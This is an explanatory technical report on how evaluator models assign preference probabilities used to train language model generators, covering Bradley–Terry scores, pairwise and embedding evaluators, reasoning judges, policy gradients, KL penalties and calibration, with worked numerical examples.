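# Generator and evaluator language models that predict preference probabilities for responses

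## A generator, an evaluator and the probability passed between them

Large language models are trained first to continue text and then to answer questions well. Much of the later training uses comparisons. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training adjusts the model to make answers like the winner more likely. People cannot judge every answer that a model writes during training, so developers use a second model instead. The model being trained, the *generator*, writes the responses. The *evaluator* takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that one would be preferred to the other. Training uses that probability to compute the loss, the quantity it tries to make small, and adjusts the generator accordingly. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding what it does, the generator is called the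 *policy*.

### How a response gets a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) uses the chain rule to calculate the probability of a whole response, multiplying together the probability of each token given everything before it. For example, if a response consists of two words and an end marker, and these three tokens had probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the response has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03. The probability that generator π writes response y to prompt x is usually written π(y | x).

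These probabilities shrink quickly with length. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion, so training code adds log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. π(y | x) measures how likely the generator is to write y, not how good y is, and a bad answer can be much more likely than a good one. The probability that y would be preferred to another response is a separate quantity, and most of what follows depends on this distinction.

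### Preference pairs and the preference probability

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses y and y', and a record of which response the judge chose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and they were as useful for learning what people wanted.

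A single choice between two responses is weak evidence because judges disagree, and the same judge may choose differently on another day. The *preference probability*, P(y ≻ y' | x), is the probability that y is preferred to y' for prompt x. A value of 0.8 might mean that four people in five would choose y, or that everyone would choose the same response and the evaluator, after its training, assigns an 80% probability to that response being y. A training loss computed from the 0.8 does not distinguish between these cases. If ties count half for each side, the probabilities in the two directions sum to 1, so P(y' ≻ y | x) = 0.2, and any response compared with itself gets 0.5.

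It often helps to restate a probability p as *log-odds*, log(p/(1−p)). An even chance has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.8 has log(4) = 1.39, and 0.2 has −1.39. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and it stretches differences between probabilities near 0 or 1, so the step from 0.98 to 0.99 covers 0.70, while the step from 0.5 to 0.6 covers 0.41. The *sigmoid* function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds back into a probability.

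The two functions meet in the *Bradley–Terry model*, the most common assumption about where preference probabilities come from. It gives each response a score of its own, r(x, y), and sets

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')).

The difference between two scores is thus the log-odds that one response beats the other. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that only these differences matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. An evaluator that produces one score per response is usually called a *reward model*.

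### Three responses to one prompt

The rest of this report uses a small example in which the generator can write three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. The evaluator gives A a 0.8 probability of beating B and a 0.6 probability of beating C, and it gives B a 0.7 probability of beating C. The probabilities for the reverse comparisons and for each response against itself follow from the rules above.

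| Response | against A | against B | against C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.633 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.467 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.400 |

The last column gives each response's *win rate*, its average preference probability against a given opponent's responses. Here the opponent is a uniform mixture, which produces A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. The win rates are (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.633 for A, (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 0.467 for B, and (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.400 for C. They average exactly 0.5 because every win for one response is a loss for another.

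A win rate doesn't settle which response is best unless the opponent is stated. Against an opponent that always writes C, response B has a win rate of 0.7 and A only 0.6, so B ranks above A even though A beats both B and C head to head. B overtakes A when the opponent writes C more than three quarters of the time.

The probabilities in the table also do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, odds of 4 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C multiply to give odds of 28 to 3 for A over C, a probability of 0.90, but the evaluator predicts 0.6. No scores for A, B and C can produce all three probabilities under this model, so they must come from a *pairwise evaluator*, which reads both responses together and need not score each one separately.

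### Fitting a probability to choices

Training an evaluator means bringing its probabilities into line with recorded choices, and the standard tool is *cross-entropy*. Let q be the predicted probability that A beats B, and let t be the label: 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B. The loss on that pair is

−[t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q)].

The evaluator's log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If it predicts that response A will win with probability 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when A wins and 1.61 when B wins.

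Suppose that judges choose response A in 80% of cases. Always predicting 0.8 then gives an average loss of 0.50, while predicting 0.95 gives 0.64 and predicting 0.6 gives 0.59. The average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency, which is why we can read an evaluator's output as a probability, at least on data like its training data.

The label t can also lie between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues set it to one half when a judge called two options equally good, and they discarded pairs that the judge could not compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, even when the right choice is obvious. This assumption keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95, so one mistake by a judge can't produce a very large loss. A label strictly between 0 and 1 is called a *soft label*. If the label records only the winner, it is a *hard label*. The distinction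 also matters when the evaluator's own probability is used as the label for training the generator.

### Once round the loop

Training the generator repeats a short cycle. The software takes a prompt from a dataset, samples several responses from the generator and passes them to the evaluator, which returns preference probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to compute a loss, then changes the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The changed generator then responds to the next prompt. The software samples tokens because always choosing the most likely one would produce only one response per prompt, leaving the evaluator nothing to compare.

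Lambert contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each action changes the situation the system faces next. Here the generator's response does not affect which prompt follows, and the feedback usually covers the whole response rather than each word.

Developers differ on when they train the evaluator. By Lambert's account, OpenAI first trained the evaluator for InstructGPT, an instruction-following model from 2022, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then trained the generator against it on about 31,000 prompts. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model at the same time. As the policy acted, people compared samples of its behaviour, and the researchers repeatedly refitted the reward model to those choices. This keeps the evaluator's training data current with the policy's behaviour, but the reward shifts while the policy learns from it.

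### Why the evaluator's number is a constant

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter. Since the evaluator is also a neural network, one might hope to connect the generator to it and compute directly how the generator's parameters should change to raise the evaluator's output.

Passing text between the models breaks that connection. The generator's token probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, but the evaluator receives discrete tokens. With the same random draw, a tiny change to a parameter almost always yields the same token, so the evaluator's output stays the same. A large enough change switches the token, and the output jumps. The slope is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives no direction for updating the generator. Feeding the evaluator a weighted blend of tokens would restore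 a slope, but an evaluator trained on ordinary text has not been trained on blends. The training code therefore normally treats the 0.8 as a constant, as it would a mark from a human examiner.

Learning is still possible, because the generator's own probabilities do have a gradient. Let R(y) be the reward for response y; it could be the win rate in the table. The expected reward is the sum over responses of π(y | x) R(y). With R held constant, its gradient is the sum of ∇π(y | x) R(y), where ∇ stands for "the gradient of". Multiplying and dividing by π(y | x) turns this into

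the sum over y of π(y | x) · R(y) · ∇log π(y | x).

That is an average over responses the generator writes, so sampling a few of them gives an estimate. This method, called the *policy gradient*, makes each sampled response more or less likely in proportion to its reward. Xiao and Zhu stress that the reward need not be differentiable, so any reward function will work. For example, the evaluator might be a model behind a company's interface, with inaccessible parameters.

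In practice, one first subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. In the example the average is 0.5, so A has a weight of +0.133, B of −0.033 and C of −0.100. If a toy generator writes each response a third of the time and has one adjustable log-weight per response, a gradient step of size 1 moves its probabilities from 0.333 each to 0.348 for A, 0.329 for B and 0.322 for C. B's probability falls even though B beats C comfortably, because its win rate is below average. In a real generator, all responses share billions of parameters, so raising A's probability also changes answers to other prompts.

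The constant carries little information, because it is one number for several hundred tokens and doesn't show which of them affected the comparison's outcome. Working that out takes many samples. A preference probability can also serve as a label on a pair of responses. The loss then compares it with a quantity computed from the generator's own probabilities, and the gradient again runs only through those probabilities.

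### The reference model and the KL penalty

Left to itself, the toy generator would go on until it wrote A every time. With a real generator and a fallible evaluator that is dangerous, since the response with the highest reward may be one that the evaluator simply misjudges. Developers therefore keep a fixed copy of the generator, usually from the start of this phase of training, and charge the generator for moving away from it. The copy is the *reference model*, π_ref. The charge is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

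KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum over y of π(y | x) · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

The penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as the generator assigns more probability to responses that the reference model rarely produces. Computing it exactly would require summing over all possible texts, which is infeasible, so Xiao and Zhu estimate it as the log-probability of a sampled response under the generator minus its log-probability under the reference model. Training then maximizes expected reward minus β times the penalty, where the developer chooses β. Lambert writes that a larger β keeps the generator closer to its starting point and leaves it less room to increase reward.

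Suppose the reference model in the example writes A, B and C a third of the time each, and β is 0.1. A generator that always writes A has a win rate of 0.633 and a divergence of log 3, or 1.10, so its score after the penalty is 0.523. A generator that writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each has a lower win rate, 0.593, but its divergence is only 0.46, so its score is higher, at 0.547. The penalty keeps some variety in the output, but it doesn't make the evaluator more accurate. If A's high win rate were a mistake, both generators would still favour A.

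### Where the arrangement came from

Bradley and Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, long before language models existed. Christiano and colleagues brought it into deep reinforcement learning in 2017, with Atari games and simulated robots. Human judges compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough to train it, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, studied preference models for a general assistant whose users saw two responses and picked one. They expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in step with the preference model's ability to recognize good behaviour. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a language model to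 make some of the comparisons. It received each pair as a multiple-choice question together with a written principle about harm. Its answers supplied the labels for harmlessness, while people still labelled helpfulness, and a preference model trained on both sets of labels provided the reward. Researchers at Google then extended AI-written labels to helpfulness and summarization, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Training on answers that a program can check, as in mathematics, has since taken a growing share of the effort, but Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, still attributes most preference tuning to Bradley–Terry models.

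## How an evaluator arrives at a preference probability

Developers usually build an evaluator from a language model that already follows instructions, because such a model can read a prompt and a response. They then need it to output one number between 0 and 1, the probability that one response is preferred to another. The model can read the two responses separately or together, and it can output the number immediately or write out some reasoning first. These choices determine which combinations of probabilities the evaluator can express and how much computation it takes to compare K responses to one prompt, a comparison repeated for every prompt in training.

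### One score per response

A Bradley–Terry evaluator reads the prompt and a single response. Developers add a linear layer on top of the language model, and this layer outputs one number, the score r(x, y). Each training example holds a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and training minimizes

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

which is the cross-entropy loss with the judge's choice as a hard label. Scoring K responses takes K passes through the model. All K(K−1)/2 preference probabilities then follow by subtraction, and the two directions of a comparison always sum to 1.

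The running example shows a limitation of Bradley–Terry scores. If the probability is 0.8 for A over B and 0.7 for B over C, the scores must give 0.90 for A over C, so no scores can reproduce all three probabilities in the table, where A over C is 0.6. The preferences have a consistent order, since A beats both of the others and B beats C, but Bradley–Terry scores also constrain how large the preferences can be relative to each other.

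If judges choose in these proportions, training settles on a compromise. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's win rate against the policy that wrote the training responses. Suppose that policy writes A, B and C equally often. The fitted evaluator then gives A 0.67 against B and 0.73 against C, and it gives B 0.57 against C. The win rates are exactly right, at 0.633, 0.467 and 0.400, but all three pairwise probabilities are wrong. These errors would affect a loss that uses the probability for one particular pair, but not a loss that uses only win rates against that same policy.

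### Reading both responses together

A pairwise evaluator avoids the compromise by taking the prompt and both responses as a single input. PairRM, from 2023, is a well-known example. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how PairRM joins the prompt, the first response and the second response with separators, then uses a classification layer on the last token to predict which response wins. Training minimizes −log P(y_w ≻ y_l | x). Because the evaluator processes each pair separately, its prediction for A against C need not agree with the other two, and it can output 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

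Munos and colleagues built their evaluator from T5X, a family of Google language models. The prompt gives the model a text and two summaries and asks it to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. The software passes the model's raw value for one arbitrarily chosen token through the sigmoid function instead of having the model generate that output. Training on 92,820 human comparisons turns the result into a preference probability. A version with 3 billion parameters reached a peak accuracy of about 0.78 on held-out comparisons, against 0.76 for a single-score evaluator of the same size. The gain is small, and the test set contained only comparisons with high-confidence labels. Accuracy measures only whether the preferred summary got a probability of at least 0.5, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 count equally.

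Reading both responses together does not always help. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, compared single-score evaluators with a pairwise evaluator that also answered without reasoning. The pairwise evaluator sometimes did better on helpfulness and harmlessness but consistently did worse on instruction following and mathematics. They suggest this is because language models' original training includes few side-by-side comparisons and because judging two responses at once is harder than judging one.

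Comparing every pair among K responses takes K(K−1)/2 passes, and the model processes two responses in each pass instead of one. For 8 responses that is 28 passes, and for 32 responses it is 496. The number doubles if the software runs each pair in both orders. One reason to do this is that in most language models a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes the first response without access to the second. Zhang and colleagues report that shuffling the order during training reduces the resulting asymmetry but leaves a good deal of it. If the evaluator gives A 0.86 when A comes first and 0.74 when B comes first, averaging the two gives 0.80.

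Training a generator doesn't always require the full table. Munos and colleagues compare each response the generator writes with only one sampled opposing response. This makes the reward noisier, because it depends on which opposing response was sampled.

### Comparing embeddings instead of scores

Zhang and colleagues wanted the freedom of a pairwise evaluator at the price of a single-score one. Their *general preference model* reads each response on its own, like a Bradley–Terry evaluator, but outputs a short list of numbers, an *embedding*, in place of one score. A fixed formula then compares two embeddings. In the simplest version each response has two numbers, (a, b), and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

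s(i ≻ j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j.

Swapping i and j flips the sign of s, so the probabilities in the two directions sum to 1, and a response compared with itself gets 0.5. For longer embeddings, the evaluator applies the same formula to successive pairs of numbers and adds the results. As with the other designs, the probability σ(s) can be fit with cross-entropy.

This is enough to represent the running example. If A has the embedding (1, 0), B has (0, 1.39) and C has (−0.61, 0.41), the formula gives log-odds of 1.39 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0.41 for A over C. The sigmoid converts these to probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a_i − a_j, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. Three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle produce a cycle, in which each response beats the next one around the circle.

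The model needs K passes to embed K responses, and each comparison then takes a few multiplications. Zhang and colleagues proved that embeddings of 2k numbers can represent any table of log-odds among 2k responses. The version they trained is slightly more restricted because it scales every embedding to length 1 and weights each pair of numbers by an amount computed from the prompt alone. Under that restriction, the running example needs two pairs of numbers instead of one. Whatever the formula, the model has to compute each embedding without access to the rival response, so it can't check one answer's arithmetic against the other's.

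Zhang and colleagues trained both designs on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark in which an evaluator picks the better of two responses to chat, safety and reasoning prompts. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy rose from 74.9% for single scores to 82.3% for embeddings of six numbers. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, it rose only from 90.6% to 91.9%, and accuracy on safety and reasoning fell slightly. Both embedding results are the best of four embedding sizes on that same benchmark, so the second gain is weak evidence. On comparisons they constructed to be cyclic, embeddings reached 100% accuracy and single scores between 50% and 63%. This confirms that the formula can represent a cycle but doesn't show how often cycles occur in ordinary preference data.

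The effect on generators was mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained one generator against each kind of 8-billion-parameter evaluator, and OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo judged the generators' outputs against its own. After three rounds of training with the team's own loss, the generator trained against the embedding evaluator had a win rate of 41.5%, compared with 38.6% for the other generator. Its responses had also grown to an average of 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969. After correcting for length, its win rate was lower than the other generator's, at 39.0% compared with 40.4%.

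### Asking a language model for a letter

It is also possible to skip the special output layer. The software shows a language model the prompt and two responses labelled A and B, asks which is better, and reads the probabilities of the next token. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so the software divides:

P(A wins) = p("A") / (p("A") + p("B")).

If the model puts 0.36 on "A" and 0.09 on "B", the preference probability for A is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.8. This design uses the same input and number of passes as the pairwise evaluator, but it doesn't require collecting human comparisons first. The instructions can also state what counts as better, and changing them changes the evaluator.

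In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues obtained harmlessness labels from a language model in this way, using the normalized probabilities as soft labels. When they let the model reason first, its reasoning usually ended by naming the better option. This made the next token almost certain, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which improved the trained assistant's behavior. However, since 0.7 and 0.99 both become 0.6, the clamped label retains little beyond which response won.

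Lee and colleagues, the Google researchers who extended AI-written labels to summarization, normalized the probabilities of "1" and "2" in the same way and averaged over both orders. In both projects, the researchers then used the labels to train a separate evaluator that gives each response one score. This reduces the computation needed for training, because the large model labels each pair once and the smaller evaluator scores everything the generator writes afterwards. Using one score per response also brings back the Bradley–Terry constraint.

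Developers can also train an evaluator to choose the letter of the preferred response. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to minimize the negative log-probability of the letter marked as the winner in the training data. Before training, when the model had to name a letter immediately, it picked the marked winner in 52.25% of held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions whose preference labels come from an AI model. Guessing would get 50%. After training, its accuracy was around 73–74%, about the same as a Bradley–Terry evaluator built from the same model.

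### When the evaluator reasons first

Prompting the same untrained model to reason before answering raised its accuracy on UltraFeedback to 67.75%. Reasoning also changes what the preference probability is. The model samples its reasoning token by token, as it samples any text, so a second run on the same pair can follow a different line and reach a different verdict. Let z stand for one such piece of reasoning, a *trace*. The probability that the evaluator prefers y to y' is then an average over all the traces it might have written:

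Given a prompt x and two responses, y and y', the evaluator generates intermediate text z before judging which response is better. The probability that y is preferred to y' is the average of the preference probabilities given each possible z, weighted by the probability π(z | x, y, y') of generating that z: P(y ≻ y' | x) = Σ_z π(z | x, y, y') · P(y ≻ y' | x, y, y', z).

Here π(z | x, y, y') is the probability that the evaluator writes trace z, and the last factor is the probability of the verdict given z. That factor is usually near 0 or 1 because, as Bai and colleagues found, the trace usually states which response is better. A single trace is therefore a poor estimate of the average. If the average probability for A is 0.8, the evaluator will be nearly certain of A in about four of five traces and nearly certain of B in the rest.

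The software can't sum over all possible traces, so it samples n of them and counts votes. If 26 of 32 traces favour response A, the estimate is 0.81. Its standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which for p = 0.8 is 0.20 with 4 traces and 0.07 with 32. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 1,600 traces. Averaging the token probabilities instead of the votes is slightly more precise, but the gain is small when each probability is close to 0 or 1.

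Many systems keep the majority verdict and discard the vote share. Mahan and colleagues found that taking the majority of 32 votes raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench. Voting only reduces sampling randomness, so when most traces make the same mistake on a pair, more votes make the wrong verdict more likely.

The amount of compute the designs use now differs by a factor of more than a hundred. In the table, n is the number of traces per comparison.

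| Design | Input to each pass | Output | Training loss | Cost for K responses | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | one response | a score | −log σ(score difference) | K passes | 8 |
| Pairwise evaluator | both responses | a probability | −log P(winner beats loser) | K(K−1)/2 passes, doubled for both orders | 28 or 56 |
| General preference model | one response | an embedding | cross-entropy on σ(s) | K passes | 8 |
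| Prompted language model | both responses and a question | normalized letter probabilities | none, or −log p(correct letter) | K(K−1)/2 passes, doubled for both orders | 28 or 56 |
| Reasoning, pairwise | both responses and a question | vote share over n traces | losses or rewards on traces | nK(K−1)/2 traces, doubled for both orders | 896 or 1,792 with n = 32 |

These figures understate how slow the method in the last row is. A pass in the other rows reads existing text, which the hardware can process in parallel, but the model has to write a trace one token at a time, and a trace may run to hundreds of tokens.

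### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much the prompts differ from the evaluator's training data. Mahan and colleagues trained reasoning evaluators without human-written reasoning. The model samples several reasoning traces for each training pair, and software sorts them by whether their verdicts match the dataset's label. In one version, the model is trained to imitate the traces whose verdicts match. Another version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of one text relative to another, with the matching traces as winners and the others as losers.

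Imitation alone left accuracy on UltraFeedback unchanged at 67.4%. DPO raised it to 73.9%, so the failed traces evidently contained information that the successful ones lacked. In one of Mahan and colleagues' examples, a user asked for two species that live in the ocean. One response named two, and the other named three in a fuller sentence. The untrained evaluator chose the second response and praised its detail, while the trained one noted that the user had asked for two species.

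They ran the experiment on UltraFeedback and on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic. Each time, they tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, whose prompts come from elsewhere. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the last column covers only RewardBench's reasoning prompts.

| Evaluator | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench reasoning after UltraInteract |
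|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, untrained | 67.75 | 75.2 or 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Bradley–Terry | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 |
| Reasoning, trained with DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

On familiar data, the reasoning evaluator was no more accurate than one that gave a plain score, and on UltraInteract it was about four points less accurate. On unfamiliar data, it did better than the others and kept most of its accuracy. Among the evaluators trained on UltraInteract, the Bradley–Terry evaluator did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning prompts, and the best evaluator without reasoning reached 70.8%, still below the model they all started from.

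The size of the advantage is uncertain. Mahan and colleagues give two figures for the untrained evaluator on RewardBench, so the gain from training on UltraFeedback was either 4 or nearly 7 points. Every reasoning evaluator in the comparison also had 32 votes, while the Bradley–Terry evaluator had one pass. Training on mathematics and code lowered the reasoning evaluator's score on RewardBench's other prompts from 78.0% to 75.0%.

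The source of the reasoning traces also mattered. One evaluator was trained on reasoning from a model that was given the correct verdict and then wrote a justification for it. This evaluator matched the DPO version on familiar pairs but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that it learned to reproduce reasoning it would not have written itself, and that this failed on new prompts.

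### Training through the average

Since 2025, reasoning evaluators have usually been trained with reinforcement learning. The evaluator writes a trace and a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human choice and 0 if not. This reward doesn't train the evaluator to match preference probabilities. Suppose that judges choose A in 80% of cases and the evaluator's traces favour A with probability q. Its expected reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the evaluator to choose A every time. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest at q = 0.8. An evaluator trained heavily on this reward may therefore pick the right winner, while the share of its traces that favour A is not meaningful as a probability.

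Feng and colleagues keep the cross-entropy loss and differentiate it through the reasoning. Their evaluator judges each response separately. It writes a trace o about response y, then the software asks whether the response is good and reads off the probability of "Yes". Averaging that probability over traces gives p⁺ for the response that the judge preferred and p⁻ for the other, and the preference probability is

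P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻).

Suppose four traces about response A give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, and four traces about B give 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so the preference probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. This method is still a Bradley–Terry model, with log p⁺ and log p⁻ as the scores, so the constraint in the running example still applies even with reasoning. The advantage is that comparing K responses with n traces each takes only nK traces, which is 32 for 8 responses with 4 traces each.

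The evaluator must average each response's scores across traces before dividing. Suppose one response's two traces give 0.9 and 0.1, and its rival's traces both give 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so the preference probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Dividing trace by trace first gives 0.64 and 0.17, which average to 0.40. A training method therefore can't simply compute a loss for each trace and take the mean.

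The gradient of the loss −log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) is

−[p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻)] · (∇log p⁺ − ∇log p⁻).

The fraction in front is the probability that the evaluator gives to the wrong response. If the evaluator gives the right response a probability of 0.95, the pair has a weight of 0.05. If it is badly wrong, the weight approaches 1. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the evaluator still misjudges. A reward of 1 or 0 has no such weighting, and Feng and colleagues argue that earlier methods failed because they lacked it.

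Training then estimates ∇log p for each response from a handful of traces. Each trace gets a share of the credit in proportion to its "Yes" probability, so the four traces about A receive 0.28, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.25. Training raises the probability of each trace about the preferred response, and of the "Yes" that follows it, according to the trace's share. It does the reverse for the rejected response. The estimate approaches the exact value as the number of traces grows, but Feng and colleagues used four per response, which leaves some bias. Their method, Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization, uses the update rule of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the traces. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each sample's reward with those of its group.

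The new evaluator, trained from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 70.4% accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness, 61.4% on instruction following and 85.4% on mathematics. A pairwise evaluator trained on right-or-wrong rewards reached 64.7%, 52.2% and 53.7%. The margins over a plain Bradley–Terry evaluator were narrower. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the new method scored 70.5% against 69.2% on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 81.6% against 77.2% on mathematics. The helpfulness and harmlessness test had 1,000 pairs, for which sampling error alone is nearly 3 points either way, so only the mathematics result suggests much of a difference. Removing the weight in front of the gradient lowered accuracy to 59.1% and 62.1%, a much larger effect than any gain from reasoning.

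This seems to conflict with the results of Mahan and colleagues, whose reasoning evaluators kept up with Bradley–Terry scores, but the tests were different. Feng and colleagues took one trace per judgment, without voting, and tested on the same kinds of task as in training, although the mathematics problems came from different collections. In both sets of results, a plain score was hard to beat on familiar kinds of task.

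### Reasoning only when quick answers disagree

Most comparisons don't need long reasoning. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model answer the same prompt several times without reasoning, at varied sampling settings, and measure the share of runs that give the most common answer. If that share is at least 0.8, the software returns that answer. Otherwise, the model writes several longer reasoning traces, and a small scoring model picks the best one. About 58% of the benchmark samples they examined reached the 0.8 threshold and needed no reasoning.

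On a benchmark of chat, mathematics, code and safety prompts, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning evaluator averaged 70.1%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-score evaluator, had the same average but scored higher on the easy pairs (89.0% against 79.5%) and lower on the hard ones (46.6% against 59.5%). The two evaluators differ in base model and training data, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference, but this is the pattern one would expect if reasoning helps mainly where a first impression is misleading.

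The system returns an answer, not a preference probability, and its stopping rule would need some thought before anyone used the system to produce one. The model's quick answers can agree and still be wrong. When they disagree, the cause may be a real split in people's preferences rather than a question that needs more reasoning. If people split 60 to 40 between responses A and C, an evaluator that reproduces the split will give quick answers that disagree on every run, which triggers the long reasoning each time though there is nothing further to work out.

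### Dependence on the policy that wrote the training data

Reading both responses together has another claimed advantage when the generator changes. An evaluator learns from comparisons between responses that some policy wrote. Munos and colleagues argue that a single-score evaluator depends on which policy wrote them, while a pairwise evaluator "essentially does not".

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a pairwise evaluator minimizes cross-entropy by predicting, for each pair, the proportion of judges who prefer the first response. That proportion stays the same however often the pair appears in the data. If the evaluator instead gives each response a single score, that score is used in every comparison that includes the response, so training trades errors on some pairs against errors on others, and common pairs count for more. Munos and colleagues proved that whenever preferences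 don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best scores change with the policy that generated the responses.

In the running example, when the policy wrote A, B and C equally often, the fitted scores gave A a 0.67 probability of beating B. If the policy instead writes C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, that probability falls to 0.48, although four in five judges still prefer A to B. It falls because the scores have to reproduce the win rates against a policy that mostly writes C, and B does better than A against C. An ideal pairwise evaluator would predict 0.8 in both cases.

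Munos and colleagues acknowledge that real evaluators have limited data and flexibility. A pairwise evaluator's accuracy still depends on how much data it has near the pair it is judging, and they describe the reduced dependence as a "general expectation". In the example, when the policy writes C 80% of the time, only 2% of sampled pairs compare A with B, so 1,000 comparisons contain about 20 of them. An estimate of 0.8 from 20 judgments has a standard error of 0.09. If the policy wrote all three responses equally often, there would be about 222 such pairs, and the error would be 0.03. If the policy never writes A, the data contain no judgments of A, and the evaluator's 0.8 or 0.3 is an extrapolation from other responses.

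So the claim holds for one source of dependence. Scores are systematically off when preferences don't fit them, and more data from the same policy won't correct that. More data does help a pairwise evaluator, if it includes the right pairs. Munos and colleagues conclude that when training proceeds in rounds, with judges comparing new responses from an improved generator, developers can keep a pairwise evaluator and update it with the new comparisons, but they have to refit a score from the beginning. This matters less the better the Bradley–Terry model fits real preferences, because with a good fit the best scores hardly depend on the policy either.

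Munos and colleagues did not test the claim by varying the policy that generated the data. Their comparison of 0.78 with 0.76 used the same dataset for both designs. The closest evidence comes from Mahan and colleagues, who also trained PairRM-style evaluators. After training on mathematics and code, these evaluators, like the others, transferred poorly to RewardBench, where both the prompts and the responses were new. This is a larger shift than a generator undergoes over a few rounds of training, but it suggests that reading two responses side by side does little to keep an evaluator accurate once the responses no longer resemble the training data.

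## Whether the probabilities can be trusted: calibration and response order

We can check whether an evaluator's 0.8 is right only if we know what it describes. It could be the *share* of annotators (the people who compare responses) who would prefer y, the evaluator's *confidence* that y is the one correct response, or a *margin*, meaning that y is only moderately better.

### Share, confidence and margin

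Suppose the prompt is a long multiplication, and one response is correct while the other is off by a digit. Every annotator who works it out picks the correct response, so its share is 1. An evaluator that multiplies unreliably might be only 80% confident, and giving it a calculator would move that confidence close to 0 or 1. If the prompt asks for a poem and 80 of every 100 readers prefer one of the two responses, its share is 0.8, and further checking won't change it. If two responses are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, almost everyone prefers the clean copy, so the share and the confidence are both close to 1, but the margin is tiny.

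In the Bradley–Terry model, share and margin are equivalent, since a score difference of 1.39 always means a share of 0.8. This fails for the spelling mistake, where a very small difference in quality produces near-unanimity.

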